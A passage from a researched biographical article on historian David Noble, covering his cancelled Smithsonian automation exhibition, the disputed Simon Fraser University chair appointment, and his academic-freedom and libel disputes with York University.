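The second half of his story has some indirect support. The American Historical Association's *1991 Annual Report* (1991) records that its Professional Division, which deals with ethics, received four formal complaints that year and upheld one about faculty tenure. Susan Socolow, who headed the division, wrote that it usually referred tenure disputes to the American Association of University Professors because it lacked the expertise and staff for them, and that it investigated only "egregious cases". The report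 does not name the historian or the university.

The dates fit only loosely. Five years from September 1986 is September 1991, and another year of study would put the association's verdict in 1992. If Noble was rounding, the complaint could well have been his. But the report does not give the division's reasons, so it is unclear whether the historians objected to political bias, a breach of procedure or something else.

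### "Automation Madness"

The Smithsonian dispute is better documented. Richard Bachmann, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan who studies the history of automation, went through the Smithsonian's archives and Noble's papers at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst. According to his paper *In Search of an Exhibit that Never Came to Be*, the National Museum of American History, the Smithsonian museum that hired Noble, had been planning an exhibition on automation and robots since the late 1970s. Brooke Hindle, its director at the time, said the exhibition lacked only money and a curator who wanted to do it. By 1983 the museum had made Noble its Curator for Industrial Automation. In January 1984 his superiors accepted his proposal for "Automation Madness: Boys and Their Toys", which was to open in July.

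Noble's exhibition script ran to 65 pages. He planned to open with R2-D2 and C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robots, which the museum acquired for the show. He would then argue that men built automata and robots out of a wish to create life without women, using exhibits that included a mechanical crawling baby doll from 1871. The exhibition would have been an early public presentation of this idea, since his book on gender and science did not appear until 1992.

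Another part of the show dealt with automation as a means of controlling workers. Noble, who had just lost his job at MIT, planned to include objects related to MIT's numerically controlled milling machine of 1952 and a picture of Darth Vader. Luke Skywalker would have represented machine designs from the 1950s that relied on the operator's skill. The last case was to hold an Enoch's hammer, one of the heavy sledgehammers the Luddites used to smash shearing frames. The Ewoks, the small forest fighters of the third Star Wars film, were to represent the Luddites.

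Noble said in 1998 that he had expected a budget for his exhibitions but instead had to "go out and hustle" for funds from companies, the Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers, whose president's wife was the museum's fundraiser. He was in effect asking employers to pay for a show about how employers used machines against their workers. Daniel recalled in *OAH president forcefully condemns Smithsonian practices* that before the 1980s Congress had paid for most Smithsonian exhibits and curators had been responsible for their scope and content.

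In early March 1984 Roger Kennedy, Hindle's successor as the museum's director, and Arthur Molella, chairman of its science and technology department, put Molella's deputy, William Withuhn, in charge of the project. Both sides agree that the managers then wanted to postpone the opening and that Noble objected, but they disagree about nearly everything after that.

Noble believed that Kennedy and Molella disliked the exhibition's message. He suspected that they had brought in Withuhn to restrain him, and that they feared offending Lucasfilm, the maker of *Star Wars*, with which the museum hoped to make a merchandise deal. In early June, he said, Withuhn cancelled the show without consulting him, and he found out from a memo sent to everyone who had worked on it.

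Kennedy told his superior that "ideology has nothing whatever to do with this matter". According to the managers, Noble himself had cancelled the exhibition in a fit of rage because he would not accept a slight change of date. Kennedy formally charged him with disrupting the museum's business, insubordination, making false statements, making malicious statements about seven employees, and absence without leave.

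The claim that Noble cancelled his own exhibition is hard to believe, because shortly after the memo of 5 June he wrote to Withuhn to dispute the reasons it gave, and he tried to get the museum's staff to press for a new date. One of his handwritten flyers read "Free R2D2" and was signed by "The R2D2 Defense Committee". The charges about his conduct are easier to believe, since Noble did fight in this way, but Kennedy was a party to the quarrel and defending himself to his own boss. Noble's explanation, that the exhibition's message was the problem, also has a weakness, because the same managers had accepted his proposal in January.

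Money may explain the timing better. At about the time Withuhn took over, the museum had the budget reassessed. Crowds were already coming to see an exhibition about the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*, and the extra guards needed to protect two famous robots from their fans doubled the projected cost of "Automation Madness". Lucasfilm also refused to let the museum profit from souvenirs of the robots. Bachmann found no document that settles which of the three explanations is right, and leaves them all open. They are compatible, because a director facing twice the expected cost has less reason to defend a show that might offend the companies he would have to ask for the money.

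Relations worsened steadily over the summer. Noble accused the three managers of harassment and slander, and in September 1984 he resigned because he felt he had to. The archival evidence indicates a resignation, although Rancourt and Noble's 1998 interviewers said he was fired. It also indicates that he stayed for less than the two years reported by Misa and others.

The lawsuit is more doubtful. In the statement published by rabble.ca, Noble's family and friends wrote that he had sued the Smithsonian for stifling the exhibition. No second source has come to light, and Bachmann, who worked in both sets of papers, does not mention a suit. But his essay is mostly about the exhibition and stops soon after Noble left, so the omission doesn't rule out a suit. The family may have been thinking of the accusations Noble made against his managers that summer. The museum kept the robots and now displays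 them in an exhibition about American entertainment.

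## The disputes at Simon Fraser University and York University

Noble was a tenured professor at York when Simon Fraser University began considering him for its J.S. Woodsworth Chair in the autumn of 2000. The chair was a senior professorship paid for by an endowment whose purpose suited him. Woodsworth was a Methodist minister who gave up the ministry to work for the poor, sat in Parliament and founded the Cooperative Commonwealth Federation, a socialist party. In 1919 he was jailed on a charge of seditious libel that never went to trial. The chair's two earlier holders had served short terms, and the humanities department now wanted a permanent holder who was an activist as well as a scholar.

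Most of what is known about the appointment comes from CAUT's 2003 report. CAUT took Noble's side, but its investigators interviewed both the administrators and the professors and had the university's internal memos, so the dates and votes in the report are probably reliable.

### The appointment, January to November 2001

Simon Fraser had two overlapping appointment policies. One required departments to advertise every academic post and to encourage applications from under-represented groups. The other covered specially funded chairs and had no such equity rule. An associate vice-president told Stephen Duguid, who chaired the humanities department, that the university had often filled endowed chairs without a search, so the department did not advertise. It drew up a list of 21 people, including four women and an Aboriginal man, and cut it to four white men, one of whom was not interested.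 John Pierce, the dean of arts, knew the department was not advertising and, as far as CAUT could tell, did not object.

Noble visited from 11 to 14 January 2001. The university's new president, Michael Stevenson, had come from York, where he was vice-president during a faculty strike in 1997. According to Times Higher Education, Noble had criticised him over the strike. Noble did so again at an informal interview, and said that any involvement by Stevenson would be a bad sign for his own candidacy. Pierce walked in while Noble was talking and later told colleagues that he had shown poor judgement.

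Even so, on 15 January the search committee made Noble its first choice, with five votes in favour and one abstention. Duguid recalled Pierce saying that the committee had made the right decision.

By 23 January Pierce had changed his mind. He had mentioned Noble at a lunch for deans, and Ron Marteniuk, the dean of applied sciences, said he had heard that Noble was not very collegial. Marteniuk soon passed on a story that Noble had interrupted a speaker at a conference on distance education, shouted "Nuremberg, Nuremberg" and stopped him from finishing. Marteniuk had not been there. The speaker, Tom Calvert, told CAUT that the exchange was heated but that Noble had let him finish and had not shouted "Nuremberg". According to Noble, the two had argued about using students' performance data without their consent, and he had pointed out that the Nuremberg trials established informed consent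 as a basic right. CAUT concluded that the allegation was unfounded. A member of the department had also checked the story with Calvert at the time, and Pierce received a copy of the findings.

Pierce spoke the same day to Stevenson, the president, who told him that Noble's "style of interaction" needed a thorough background check. Stevenson then emailed John Waterhouse, the vice-president academic: "I'd avoid this appointment like the plague." The department had not yet voted, and no referee had written a letter. Under the university's rules, the president should have stayed out of the matter until a recommendation had passed through the department, the dean and the vice-president.

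Two days later the department endorsed Noble by nine votes to none, with one abstention, and the search committee wrote to the 12 referees he had named. Pierce meanwhile hired a consultant, Libby Dybikowski, to find out how Noble treated people who disagreed with him. British Columbia law required her to get Noble's permission before contacting anyone. He refused to let her call the people on Pierce's list, saying they knew neither him nor his work. When she asked to speak to his dean and other colleagues at York, he said his lawyer had advised him not to cooperate further, but that she could call any of his 12 referees.

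She reached 11 of them and reported on 7 February. The report listed 29 comments on Noble's strengths and four on his weaknesses, and seven referees mentioned no weaknesses. Several said that his strong opinions might upset people but that he worked well with those who did not share them. Noble had chosen the referees, so praise was to be expected, but they included Andrew Feenberg, a pioneer of online education, and others who disagreed with "Digital Diploma Mills". One unnamed referee said that Noble kept inviting him or her to events despite their disagreements. Such comments are better evidence of his collegiality than a second-hand story about a conference.

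On 20 February Pierce told Duguid that he would not support Noble. He was prepared to accept the department's second choice, although nobody had asked for letters about that candidate. The department voted for Noble again on 22 February, by seven to one with two abstentions. Pierce sent the recommendation back, and on 22 March the department voted for Noble by the same margin. Pierce now also questioned Noble's suitability for "representing the University to the wider public" and for building bridges with applied sciences. CAUT found no sign that the department had ever asked for a representative of the university, or told Noble that it wanted one.

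The case went next to the University Appointments Committee, a group of professors. On 7 May it returned the file and asked for more documents, including a fuller CV, a statement on Noble's teaching, a recommendation on tenure and evidence that the department had followed the equity rules. Its chair, Mary Lynn Stewart, later said that none of this should have taken long. Also on 7 May, Duguid asked Pierce what further references he wanted. Pierce replied the next day by proposing a new search in the autumn. The department could have answered the committee but did not, and the appointment stalled.

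The department resumed its consideration of Noble at the end of August, after an outside reviewer recommended that it get a chance to finish. Stevenson promised to pass on whatever the appointments committee decided. By then the department was divided, and it voted to continue by only six to four, with four abstentions. On 20 September Pierce told its members that about two dozen people had given him information about Noble, but he would not say who they were or what they had said. He added that "a small department must look to its future", which some members took as a threat. Pierce explained that he had meant only that they should avoid a mistake. In a postal ballot the members then split five to five, with four abstentions, on a motion to refuse the committee the documents it wanted. Duguid sent the file back anyway.

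CAUT found no clear reason for the loss of support. Members denied that the administration had pressured them, but some disliked the publicity and Noble's public statements, and others may have thought the appointment had no chance. In late November the appointments committee, which had shrunk from five members to three, unanimously recommended a new search. It cited incomplete documents, the dean's opposition and the department's divided votes. The first two votes for Noble had been almost unanimous, so the delay since May hurt his candidacy.

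### Three reviews and a settlement

Lyman Robinson, a retired law professor and university administrator from Victoria, completed the first review for Stevenson on 30 July 2001. He found that the university had not compromised Noble's academic freedom, because academic freedom is "part of the employment contract" and Simon Fraser did not employ Noble. CAUT reported that the *Globe and Mail* published the "plague" email only after Robinson had submitted his report. Stevenson said he had discussed the email with Robinson, who saw no reason to change his conclusions.

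Noble appealed against the committee's November decision, which led to the second review. A special committee of five Simon Fraser professors, chosen by agreement between the university and its faculty association, refused him a public hearing and ruled against him in August 2002. It found no bias "on grounds of personal prejudice" and no procedural irregularity that had affected the result. It treated Stevenson's email as a personal opinion that he had a right to express.

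CAUT's investigators were Howard Pawley, a former premier of Manitoba, and Gordon Shrimpton, a classicist at the University of Victoria. Based on their inquiry, CAUT concluded that the university had violated Noble's academic freedom, that both Stevenson and Pierce had shown bias or given reasonable grounds to suspect it, and that the university should offer him the chair. But it agreed with the special committee that there was no evidence of political discrimination of the kind that the province's human rights law prohibits.

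The disagreement with Robinson was about whether a job applicant has academic freedom. CAUT replied that he had relied on its policy on appointments and overlooked its broader policy on academic freedom, which protects "any member of the academic community". Simon Fraser was not bound by CAUT's policies, but its agreement with its faculty association contained the same words. Robinson could have answered that the sentence begins "The parties agree", which is typical wording for a contract between an employer and its staff. Still, CAUT's reading better fits the purpose of academic freedom, because on Robinson's reading a university could reject every outside candidate for their opinions without infringing anyone's academic freedom.

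CAUT was less convincing on collegiality. It held that merely inquiring into Noble's style of interaction violated his freedom of discussion, and that an abrasive manner should not affect an appointment unless it infringes other people's rights. But the department itself had planned to ask the referees about his collegiality, and Duguid had written to five of them that he hoped for a "coherent and civil" critique of distance learning. The university also considered cooperation with colleagues in tenure and promotion decisions, a rule that CAUT thought wrong. A dean filling a post that involved a good deal of outreach could reasonably want to know how a candidate treats people. Pierce's mistake was to rely on anonymous informants and a story that Calvert had denied.

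There is also little direct evidence that administrators opposed Noble because of his views. Duguid wrote in February 2001 that Pierce was worried about Noble's "outspoken opposition" to corporate ties and to educational technology. Pierce denied both concerns, and Duguid later conceded that he might have assumed the one about corporate ties. Marteniuk had an interest in the subject because he had helped to found a new media centre with partners such as IBM and Nortel, but CAUT did not show that this was why he repeated the story.

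The special committee wanted proof that bias had influenced someone. CAUT thought it enough that a reasonable person would suspect bias, and the university's own policy also allowed appeals on that ground. CAUT had the better argument, because professors and deans who know that the president wants to avoid a candidate "like the plague" may honestly believe that they ignored this, but nobody can check whether they did.

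None of the three reviewers was fully independent. Stevenson appointed Robinson to examine a process Stevenson was involved in, and the special committee's members worked for the university. CAUT's executive director, James Turk, was one of Noble's 12 referees and the only one Dybikowski did not call. CAUT disclosed this and said he took no part in the inquiry or in writing the report. But its president, Tom Booth, had already said that the administration seemed to dislike Noble's politics and was "trying to kill the appointment", as CAUT's *Simon Fraser University Accused of Hiring Bias* records.

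In May 2003 CAUT's officers met the university to discuss the recommendations. CAUT reported that they made progress on the appointment rules but could not agree on how Noble should take part in talks about the chair itself. Noble then leaked the report. He said he had no choice, according to Times Higher Education's *Leaked report stalls bid to end job-offer row* (2003). The Chronicle of Higher Education (2003) reported that the university broke off the talks because of the leak and Noble's decision to sue. He may have lost a chance of getting the chair, though nothing suggests that the university was about to offer it.

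The university announced a settlement of the lawsuit on 25 July 2007, though some obituaries wrongly date it to 2008. In a statement that CAUT quoted, Simon Fraser expressed "sincere regret" and admitted making mistakes in applying its policies to Noble, but said that what would have happened without those mistakes "remains uncertain". The terms are secret, and Noble could not discuss them. The university did not admit to violating his academic freedom. According to the *Chronicle* story in History News Network's *David Noble*, administrators had always said they blocked him because his CV was too short and his manner too abrasive.

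The admission is hard to reconcile with the special committee's finding that nothing had gone wrong before May 2001. But "uncertain" is probably fair, because even if everyone had followed the rules, the file would still have reached Stevenson, who did not want to appoint Noble.

### The York flyer

By the time of the settlement, Noble was also in a dispute with his own university. On 18 November 2004 he handed out a two-page flyer, "The York University Foundation: The Tail That Wags the Dog", at a film night held by a pro-Palestinian student group. Noble wrote that "staunch pro-Israel lobbyists" and fundraisers on the board had biased the foundation, which raises money for York. He listed board members with their ties to pro-Israel and Jewish organisations, and suggested that the bias might explain why York had cracked down on pro-Palestinian activists and why it planned a football stadium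 on campus.

York issued a press release the next day. Its president, Lorna Marsden, called the flyer "highly offensive" and said it singled people out by "their ethnicity and alleged political views". The release also quoted the president of York's branch of Hillel, the Jewish student organisation, on "bigotry and racism". York's release did not name Noble, but one from the Canadian Jewish Congress did. Libman (2004), the news editor of York's student newspaper, called the flyer an affront to the 14 people on the list and to everyone at York who was proud to be pro-Israel. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Professor's Lawsuit Against Several of the Major Jewish Organizations of Ontario*, Hillel had complained in a fax to York that the flyer insinuated that "Jews control York University".

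Noble, who was Jewish, denied this. He told The Varsity, in *More PR woes for York University* (2005), that he had listed directors and organisations with "absolutely zero ethnic identification". York's spokeswoman said in the same article that the university had not alleged antisemitism. York's release had presented the student group as joining in the condemnation, but the group disowned it and said that York had asked its spokespeople to condemn a flyer they had not seen.

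Noble's defence was accurate about the flyer's wording, but many of the people he named were Jewish, and some of the ties he listed were to general Jewish charities. The flyer's argument was also weak, because its list of affiliations did not show that any board member had influenced a decision about student discipline.

Noble filed a grievance for $10 million with the support of York's faculty union. The arbitrator, Russell Goodfellow, decided it in an award dated 26 September 2007 (2007 CanLII 50108), though CAUT placed it in November. He ruled that York had violated Noble's academic freedom. The university had "publicly vilified his work" without first contacting him or the union. York said it had not known who wrote the flyer, but Goodfellow thought it should have investigated, since it had heard rumours that Noble was the author.

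According to HR Reporter, Goodfellow dismissed the defamation claim because an ordinary reader of the release would not have connected it with Noble. York had to take the release off its website and pay $2,500. Turk called this a "landmark win". It was a clear win on the principle, but Goodfellow did not need to decide whether the flyer was true or fair, and the damages were a tiny fraction of what Noble had asked for.

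### The holiday complaint and the libel suit

York had cancelled classes on Rosh Hashanah and Yom Kippur since 1974. Noble argued that this discriminated against students of other faiths, and wanted York to close for every religion's holidays or for none. A spokesman replied that there were 100 to 200 religious holidays a year, according to The Forward's *University Under Fire for Holiday Policy*. A subcommittee of York's senate and its ombudswoman both found the policy acceptable. In 2006 Noble complained to the Ontario Human Rights Commission.

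In March 2008 a commission investigator wrote in a staff report that the practice "clearly results in differential treatment on the basis of creed". The commissioners had not yet considered the case, but several newspapers reported this as a ruling, an error the Ontario Human Rights Commission pointed out in *Commission corrects media reports involving York University human rights complaint* (2008). The commissioners later referred the case to the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario. York ended the practice in 2009, before the tribunal had ruled on whether it was discriminatory.

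The remaining claim was that York had punished Noble for complaining. Noble gave his side in *Public Hearing Before the Ontario Human Rights Tribunal*, before the hearings of September 2009. He wrote that York had moved his popular midday classes to early Wednesday morning and late Friday afternoon, and had ignored his report about a disruptive student. He also considered the 2004 press release a reprisal, because he had first asked York to end the holiday policy in September 2004.

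In April 2010 the tribunal's adjudicator, Michael Gottheil, dismissed all of these allegations in a 32-page decision. York University's press digest *Wounded soldiers get lost in fog of war* includes the *Toronto Star*'s account. Gottheil found no proof that York had changed the timetable to punish Noble, and no evidence that the press release was retaliation for his stand on the holidays. This is consistent with Goodfellow's award, because York could violate Noble's academic freedom without retaliating for a human rights complaint. Noble said Gottheil had accepted that York might have penalised him for his other activism.

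The libel suit lasted longest. Noble sued the foundation, Marsden, Hillel, the Canadian Jewish Congress and the United Jewish Appeal for $25 million in 2006 over the press releases. The foundation tried to have the case dismissed by arguing that a release on the internet was a broadcast, for which Ontario law allowed only six weeks to complain, according to CAUT's *York Foundation Moves to Dismiss Noble's Suit*. This argument evidently didn't end the case, which was still running four years later.

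On 5 October 2010 Noble dropped the $6 million claim against the Congress, as Kim reported. Three days later he wrote to York's president that Hillel was in effect "an agent of a foreign government". Although he had spent the previous six years defending his own right to political speech at York, he asked the university to prohibit advocacy for foreign governments on campus.

The claims against the other defendants were still open that autumn, according to The CJN's *Hillel called 'agent of a foreign government'*. No judgment or settlement is known. Ontario law does not normally let an estate sue for libel on behalf of someone who has died, so the suit probably lapsed when Noble died that December.
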